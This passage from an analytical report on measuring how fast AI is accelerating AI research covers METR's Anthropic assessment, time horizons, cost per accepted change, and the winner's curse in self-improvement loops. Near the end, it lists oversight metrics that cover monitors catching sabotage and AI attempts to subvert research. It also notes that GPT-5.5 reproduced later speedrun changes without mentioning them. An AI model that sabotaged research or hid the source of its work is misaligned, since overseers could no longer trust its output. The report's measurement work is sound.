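The second possibility is the main weakness of the estimate. In a 2025 METR trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task as developers without it. People also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Writing code with AI can also be fun, so researchers may do more of it than their research needs.

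Kwa estimated that researchers work about 2.5 times as fast, after allowing for bigger speed-ups on routine code than on important code. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush considers a twofold gain plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Rush argues that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has little value.

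The table shows how much this matters. Its last column uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Kwa, in which research progress depends on researcher speed to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Compute stays constant here.

| Assumption about the code | Growth in useful code | Researcher speed | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8-fold | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
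| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4-fold | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's example | 2.5-fold | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Researchers give higher figures when asked directly. Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain in a March 2026 poll of 130 people. That figure was the median answer, and the company expected the true one to be somewhat lower. Such answers can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, criticised the size and framing of a similar staff survey, and concluded that it provided little evidence. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because finishing a task sooner doesn't make it worth doing.

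### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on output comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

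Since October 2025, scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analyses of the data, and is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

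METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. That share would mean AI alone has made progress about 70 per cent faster on the main estimate and about 30 per cent faster on the estimate with all developers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

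Results from Anthropic's unreleased models make a one-off jump, as in the apple-picking model, less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company's public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos. Its internal models continue the faster trend, which is harder to explain as a single jump. But a year contains several model releases, so the data could still reflect a series of jumps.

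METR also reported no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed the supporting analysis. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

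Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic estimated the factor at just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

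### How much AI help would double the pace?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, started from the doubled pace and worked backwards to the help that researchers must be getting. The steps in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) are as follows:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2 to 3 times once the uncertainty about the doubling is included.
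2. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the first figure.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary gain may be around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. The takeoff calculation's estimate of a 9 per cent productivity gain per index point is based on a figure one third as large.

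A tenfold speedup is also far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times. Timing explains part of the gap, because Kwa used data from the spring and Cotra wrote in November, after stronger models had arrived. Kwa also assumed that AI helped only with coding. But the two estimates are hard to reconcile completely. Greenblatt's formula implies that capabilities would grow only about 1.3 times as fast if researchers were 2.5 times as fast and algorithms had supplied half of earlier capability growth. That is close to METR's lower figures and well below 1.9.

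The answer depends partly on how much of earlier progress came from algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. If algorithms supplied 80 per cent of earlier growth, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra's second step then gives a fivefold gain in labour.

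A model that takes little computation to train may still have taken a great deal to design. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms.

Tom Davidson of Forethought draws a different lesson from the same assessment. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to greater research effort. If so, the cost of a given improvement fell for a time, as it did in the smaller loops when someone made a new kind of change possible. Davidson considers easier progress a minor factor if AI caused most of the speed-up.

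He also argues that the doubled pace rules out the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour is useless without more experiments. Compute could still become the limit later.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons measure capability without relying on a company's own index. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent.

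In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Anthropic's article, published earlier in 2026, gave a doubling time of roughly four months, down from seven in the older trend.

The gains are smaller on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research includes both verifiable tasks and tasks that require judgement, so a 27-fold rise in the time horizon doesn't make researchers 27 times as fast.

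A time horizon also leaves out cost, because it measures task length in human hours regardless of how much is spent on tokens and computing. At a 50 per cent success rate, each success takes two attempts on average, and someone has to work out which attempt succeeded. The trend can't give a value for β, the rate at which improvements become harder to find, because a doubling of task length has no fixed relationship to a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

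### The missing cost per change

Calculating the cost of an accepted research change requires both the number of changes that improved a model and the company's total spending to find them. None of these records contains both. Even a reliable finding that progress had doubled would be consistent with very different trends in cost per change, because spending was growing too. Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, which helps pay for that compute, was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

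Research spending may not follow either figure, but they give a rough range. The table shows how the average cost of one index point would change from year to year.

| Growth in research spending | Cost per point if the pace is unchanged | Cost per point if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 3-fold | 3 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| 8-fold | 8 times as high | 4 times as high |

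So Anthropic could have doubled its pace while the cost of each gain stayed level or rose fourfold. The middle row also shows that costs can keep rising despite an acceleration. If spending triples again the next year and the pace stays at its new level, the cost per point also triples. Even if the pace is steady, AI could be supplying much of the additional research effort needed as costs rise.

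The total would have to include the compute Claude uses when working for Anthropic's researchers. If Claude replaces an hour of a researcher's time with an hour of GPU time, labour cost per change falls, but total cost may not. Experiments are another large cost, and AI lets researchers run more of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but the snapshot doesn't show how many improvements each use produced. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that check midway.

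The size of a gain is uncertain too, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. The design is equivalent to about 10 successive gains of 1 per cent in the small run and 139 in the large one. If it cost $1 million to find, each of those gains would cost about $100,000 in the small run and $7,000 in the large one. A company that tested its ideas at small scale would see improvement becoming expensive, while one that measured the same ideas in its largest models might see it becoming cheaper.

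## Which measurements would reveal diminishing returns early?

The most direct measure is the full cost per re-validated change, which is all spending, including failed trials and re-tests, divided by the number of changes that survive fresh testing. It is slow because a loop may need dozens of such changes before a trend can be distinguished from luck. Measures that use every trial, such as the mix of edits, respond sooner but are easier to misread. The expenditure horizon responds late because each new value needs a new model. The best compromise is the share of accepted gain that survives re-testing, which starts to fall as soon as real improvements become rare and costs little to check.

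### Why acceptance rates mislead

Most loops log how many changes they accept. If the test is noisy, that number can stay high long after real improvements have become scarce. Suppose every real improvement passes the test, but so do 5 per cent of useless changes. If real improvements fall from 4 per cent of proposals early in the run to 1 per cent later, the share of proposals accepted falls only from 8.8 per cent to about 6 per cent.

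| Per 100 trials | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvements | 4 | 1 | −75% |
| Useless changes accepted | 4.8 | 4.95 | +3% |
| All accepted changes | 8.8 | 5.95 | −32% |
| Trials per accepted change | 11 | 17 | +48% |
| Trials per real improvement | 25 | 100 | +300% |

The number of accepted changes falls by only a third, while the number that are real improvements falls by three quarters. The share of accepted changes that are real improvements therefore drops from 45 to 17 per cent, which is a much clearer warning of diminishing returns than the fall in the acceptance rate.

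Re-testing each accepted change once, with an equally strict test and fresh randomness, recovers most of the lost signal. The loop then keeps 4.2 changes per 100 trials early on and 1.2 later, a fall of 71 per cent. This adds only 6 to 9 per cent to the number of tests. Counting re-tested changes instead of raw acceptances also reduces the number of trials needed from each period from about 1,300 to about 470, for an 80 per cent chance of telling this decline from luck at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

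A loop can also estimate its false-acceptance rate by testing unchanged copies of the current program. Correcting the acceptance rate for false acceptances gives the yield, the share of trials that are real improvements, but late in a run this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-acceptance rate. If 5.95 per cent of trials are accepted, assuming a false-acceptance rate of 6 per cent instead of 5 cuts the estimated yield from 1 per cent to zero.

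False acceptance can be far more common than in this example. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a stricter acceptance test for self-improving agents, counts an accepted change as false if a larger audit finds no gain. By that standard, 30 to 100 per cent of the changes that a greedy loop accepted were false.

### The winner's curse

Even real improvements tend to look larger than they are. The best-scoring candidate usually wins partly by luck, which inflates its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If four candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 points, the winner will seem about 6 points better than it is on average, and with 16 candidates, nearly 11 points better.

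Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much a loop's own test score overstated its accuracy. In their loops, small language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks that included sorting questions by type and solving school mathematics problems. In every round, a loop compared four rewrites on the same small set of test items. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never saw. With 16 test items, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the unseen items. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

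The same bias can hide diminishing returns. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that improves instructions by analysing their failures, with 16 test items on the question-sorting task. Starting from the original instruction, GEPA reported a gain of 45 points, of which 18.5 were real. When restarted from its best result with a slightly larger budget, it reported a gain of 25 points, of which 1.6 were real. The reported gain fell by 44 per cent, while the real gain fell by 91 per cent.

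Luck can also make returns look worse than they are. If the current best got its high score by luck, a slightly better candidate may fail to beat it, and the loop will seem to have run out of improvements. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this, but it probably had little effect on their loops. Only 14 per cent of late candidates were better than the current best, and those by less than 2 points, which is within the measurement error. Measuring the current best again with fresh seeds (the starting values for a test's random choices) is still worthwhile before declaring a plateau.

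### Repairs and their costs

The simplest way to avoid mistaking noise for improvement is to repeat runs with new seeds. The research agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much a score varies when only the seed changes, then counts an improvement only if the gain clearly exceeds that variation over several seeds. *AutoScientists* (2026) saves computation by immediately accepting gains larger than a set multiple of the noise and rerunning only smaller ones with a second seed. The paper warns of "champion pollution", where a falsely accepted program becomes the baseline for every later comparison.

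A stricter threshold is another option. The test in *PACE* (Hu and Tang) works like a series of bets. Each test item on which the old and new versions differ is a bet of half the current stake, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. At the 5 per cent level, the loop accepts the change once the stake has grown 20-fold, which takes at least eight wins.

Strict thresholds also reject real improvements. In Hu and Tang's runs, a conventional significance test reduced the final gain on question sorting by 7 points for one model and 12 for another. None of the stricter rules they tried reliably beat keeping whatever scored better. A strict rule can therefore make gains level off by itself, and tightening the rule halfway through a run will raise the cost per accepted change even if nothing else changes.

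Auditing the loop's progress separately is a safer way to measure returns than changing the loop's rule. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used with 16 items. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. If the loop starts choosing changes by their audit scores, those scores will acquire the same bias.

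A gain that survives re-testing can still fail maintainers' review or fail to carry over to a larger model. Suppose a loop spends $1,000 per 1 per cent of accepted gain. If 70 per cent of the gain survives re-testing, 60 per cent of that is fit to merge and half of that carries over to larger models, only 21 per cent is left, at about $4,800 per 1 per cent. If the surviving share then halves, the true cost doubles, but the loop's own cost curve looks the same. Transfer tests are expensive, so it makes sense to run them on a random sample of accepted changes, because testing only the most impressive ones would bring back the winner's curse.

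### How many changes are enough?

One way to test for rising costs is to split the budget in half and count the re-validated changes in each half. If the cost per change is constant, each change is equally likely to fall in either half. In a run with 20 changes, like Karpathy's, the split would average about 13 to 7 if the cost doubled in the second half. But even at a constant cost, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

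With 20 accepted changes, a split must be 15 to 5 or wider to reach the 5 per cent significance level. A true doubling of the cost per change would produce such a split only about 30 per cent of the time, and a fourfold rise about 80 per cent of the time. Detecting a doubling 80 per cent of the time takes roughly 70 changes. Even that is optimistic, because one good idea often leads to several changes in quick succession, which makes the counts more variable. Pooling several runs makes a rise easier to detect.

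An estimate of trials per accepted change must also include the trials after the last accepted change. Suppose a loop accepts changes on trials 10, 30 and 60, then accepts nothing more before its budget runs out at trial 200. The three changes took an average of 20 trials each, but that average leaves out the 140 failed trials that followed. Dividing all 200 trials by three changes gives about 67 trials per change, which is the right estimate if the expected number of trials per change was constant.

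A run of failures can be used to estimate how many trials an accepted change currently takes. As a rule of thumb, after m failures in a row, one can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 3/m. After 140 failures, the rate is probably below 2.1 per cent, so the next change should take at least 47 trials on average. Researchers should also fix the budget in advance, since stopping just after a success leaves the wait for the next one out of the data.

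The waits between new bests normally grow somewhat longer, as the 1/n rule implies. With independent draws from a fixed distribution, each doubling of the number of trials adds 0.69 new bests on average, and it adds three or more only about 3 per cent of the time. A loop that finds three re-validated improvements between its 350th and 700th trials is therefore probably still building on earlier gains. If its rate of improvement then drops to that of random draws, it may have lost that advantage. But a single doubling without a new best is weak evidence, because independent draws produce no new best in half of all doublings.

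### Signs from every trial

The mix of edits and the number of repeated ideas provide data from every trial, including failures, and take almost no effort to collect. If a loop moves from redesigning a program to adjusting its settings, there may be few larger changes left to try. EvoTrace gives some support for this, since redesigns raised the score more reliably than most other edits.

However, Pelleriti and colleagues also found that tuning was more common among edits that produced a new best program or led to the final one than among edits in general. A shift towards tuning can therefore accompany continued progress. A rise in repetition alone doesn't distinguish a stalled run from a healthy one either, because the share of added lines that restored deleted ones rose in nearly every run, typically by about 0.3 percentage points per iteration. Counting exact matches also misses old ideas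 written in new code.

A better way to use rejected trials is to score a random sample of all proposals on a large held-out set and track the share that improve on the current best. In Hu and Tang's question-sorting runs, 75 to 100 per cent of first-round rewrites improved on the original one-sentence instruction. After the first round, 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites across their tasks improved on the current best. This share doesn't depend on the acceptance rule, but testing poor candidates thoroughly is expensive.

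### Gain per doubling and the expenditure horizon

Suppose a loop has gained 4 per cent after spending $100, 7 per cent after $200, 9 per cent after $400 and 10 per cent after $800. The three doublings added 3, 2 and 1 points, at about $33, $100 and $400 per point. The drop in gain per doubling is already visible at $400. Even a steady gain per doubling would mean a rising cost per point, because each doubling costs twice as much as the one before.

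A single run can make this measure misleading, and it can also make a worse code-evolution system look better. Oved and colleagues therefore average over many logged runs to calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of runs and iterations, without new runs.

The first day of a week-long run may also differ from a run limited to one day. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure agents' abilities, points out that an agent's strategy can depend on the budget it expects. Intermediate results from a long run therefore don't always show what an agent would achieve with a smaller budget.

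The expenditure horizon adds a comparison with people. In METR's speedrun test, it rose from zero for the oldest models to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. If it stopped rising with later models, that would suggest agents were running out of improvements they could find more cheaply than people. But each new data point requires a new model, and training on the task could raise the figure without improving general research ability.

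The horizon also becomes unstable when people and agents have similar marginal returns. Suppose people gain 0.40 per cent per $1,000, while an agent quickly gains 1 per cent and then adds 0.35 per cent per $1,000. The curves cross at $20,000. If the agent's later rate were 0.38 per cent, the curves would cross at $50,000. If the agent is ahead at every budget, the curves never cross. METR notes that it is still possible to compare what people and agents spend to reach the same score.

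### A harder problem or a weaker proposer?

Costs may rise because few improvements remain or because the proposer can't find those that do. Reruns can separate the two. In this invented example, each model spends $1,000 on an old and a recent version of the same program:

| Starting program | Gain by old model | Gain by new model |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 5% | 7% |
| June version | 1% | 3% |

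The old model's gain falls from 5 per cent on the January version to 1 per cent on the June version, so the program has become much harder for it to improve. The new model gains 3 per cent on the June version. A company that used only its latest model would have seen gains fall from 5 to 3 per cent, and would have missed both how much harder the program had become to improve and how much better the new model was at improving it.

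Hu and Tang compared different starting instructions and different models for proposing changes. On question sorting, Qwen3.5-4B gained 37 to 39 points when it started from a one-sentence instruction. When it started from a competent instruction, it gained only about 4 points on 256 test items. In a separate test, a small model gained 26 to 33 points when a larger model proposed the changes, compared with 14 to 24 when it proposed its own.

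A proposer can also get worse during a run as its record of past trials grows. Restarting the same model from the current program with an empty record tests for this. Pelleriti and colleagues' replay software allows a finer check because it can resend a saved prompt to the same model or to a different one. They replayed 36 steps at which a run had reached a new best, ten times each. The new programs almost never matched the original but typically recovered 76 per cent of its score. If recovery fell sharply late in a run, the late gains would look more like luck than repeatable improvements.

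Public leaderboards are useful for such reruns because they preserve old versions and, as METR notes, give a rough cost curve for human work. But newer models may reproduce later improvements from their training data. When METR started agents from an old speedrun record, GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in later records without mentioning them. Using a private project's history avoids most of this risk. Another useful test is to run the agent on two programs of similar quality, one already improved by people and the other by the agent. If the agent stalls only on its own program, it has probably run out of ideas while the problem still has room for improvement.

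### What companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how much of AI research AI systems do and with what effects. Eight of them bear on progress or cost:

| Metric | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Low | Tests leave out much of real research |
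| AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Depends on the people's skill |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Misses a ceiling on the best score |
| Staff estimates of productivity | High | Low | Subjective |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time is not output |
| Number of researchers and spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring changes for other reasons |
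| Division of compute between uses | Moderate to high | High | Companies may define uses differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Also rises with larger training runs |

The other six concern oversight. They cover tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage, evaluations of misaligned behaviour, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, defects in AI-generated work, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and the actions AI may take without approval. None of the 14 metrics counts accepted research changes. The defect rate comes closest to a survival share, and the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score can be used to measure gains in a company's cost curve.

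Cunningham and colleagues make several requests for data on spending. They ask companies how much they spend on research in total and how they divide it between staff, experiments and running AI models for research, for which they found no public data. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, to measure algorithmic efficiency, and the share of technical advances that AI produced.

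Spending has to be adjusted for input prices before it can be used to measure research effort. Suppose a company's research spending and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year. If input prices stay the same, effort also triples and the return to research is 1. If they fall by a fifth, effort rises 3.75-fold and the return is ln 3 / ln 3.75, or 0.83. A fall in the return over several years would suggest diminishing returns. But Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly but wages don't.

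They also propose assigning teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute to find out which limits progress. That would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human labour, and cheapest to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling researchers alone but much from doubling both, experiments would be the likely bottleneck.

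Secrecy is a major obstacle to these measurements because competitors can learn about a company's resources and productivity from its compute use. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for initial training. Companies also have reasons to misreport their figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that some might understate automation for fear of government intervention, while strong results help with marketing and recruitment. They recommend outside checks and confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry totals. Such totals would protect individual companies but could hide rising costs at one if costs fell at another.

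Most of these figures also arrive late, because they describe automation that has already happened. They may not rise smoothly with progress either. If one human task holds back everything else, automating it could speed up research sharply while barely changing the figures.

### The measures compared

The table runs from the earliest measure to the latest. The mix of edits is the easiest to misread.

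| Measure | Early sign | Main confounder | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit types and repeated ideas | More tuning and more restored code | Both can rise during real progress | Compare with re-validated gains |
| Surviving share of accepted gain | Falls while acceptances hold up | Small or reused test sets | Fresh seeds and a separate audit |
| Gain per doubling of spending | Each doubling adds less | One lucky or unlucky run | Average several runs |
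| Waiting times | Fewer re-validated changes in the second half of the budget | Few events, unfinished waits | Fixed budgets and pooled runs |
| Full cost per re-validated change | Rises from one period to the next | Changes differ in size | Also report cost per 1 per cent gained |
| Expenditure horizon | New models stop extending it | Uncertain human costs, training on the task | Several private tasks, one fixed human cost |
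| Company-wide return to research | Efficiency grows more slowly relative to effort | Price changes and missing data | A price index and outside checks |
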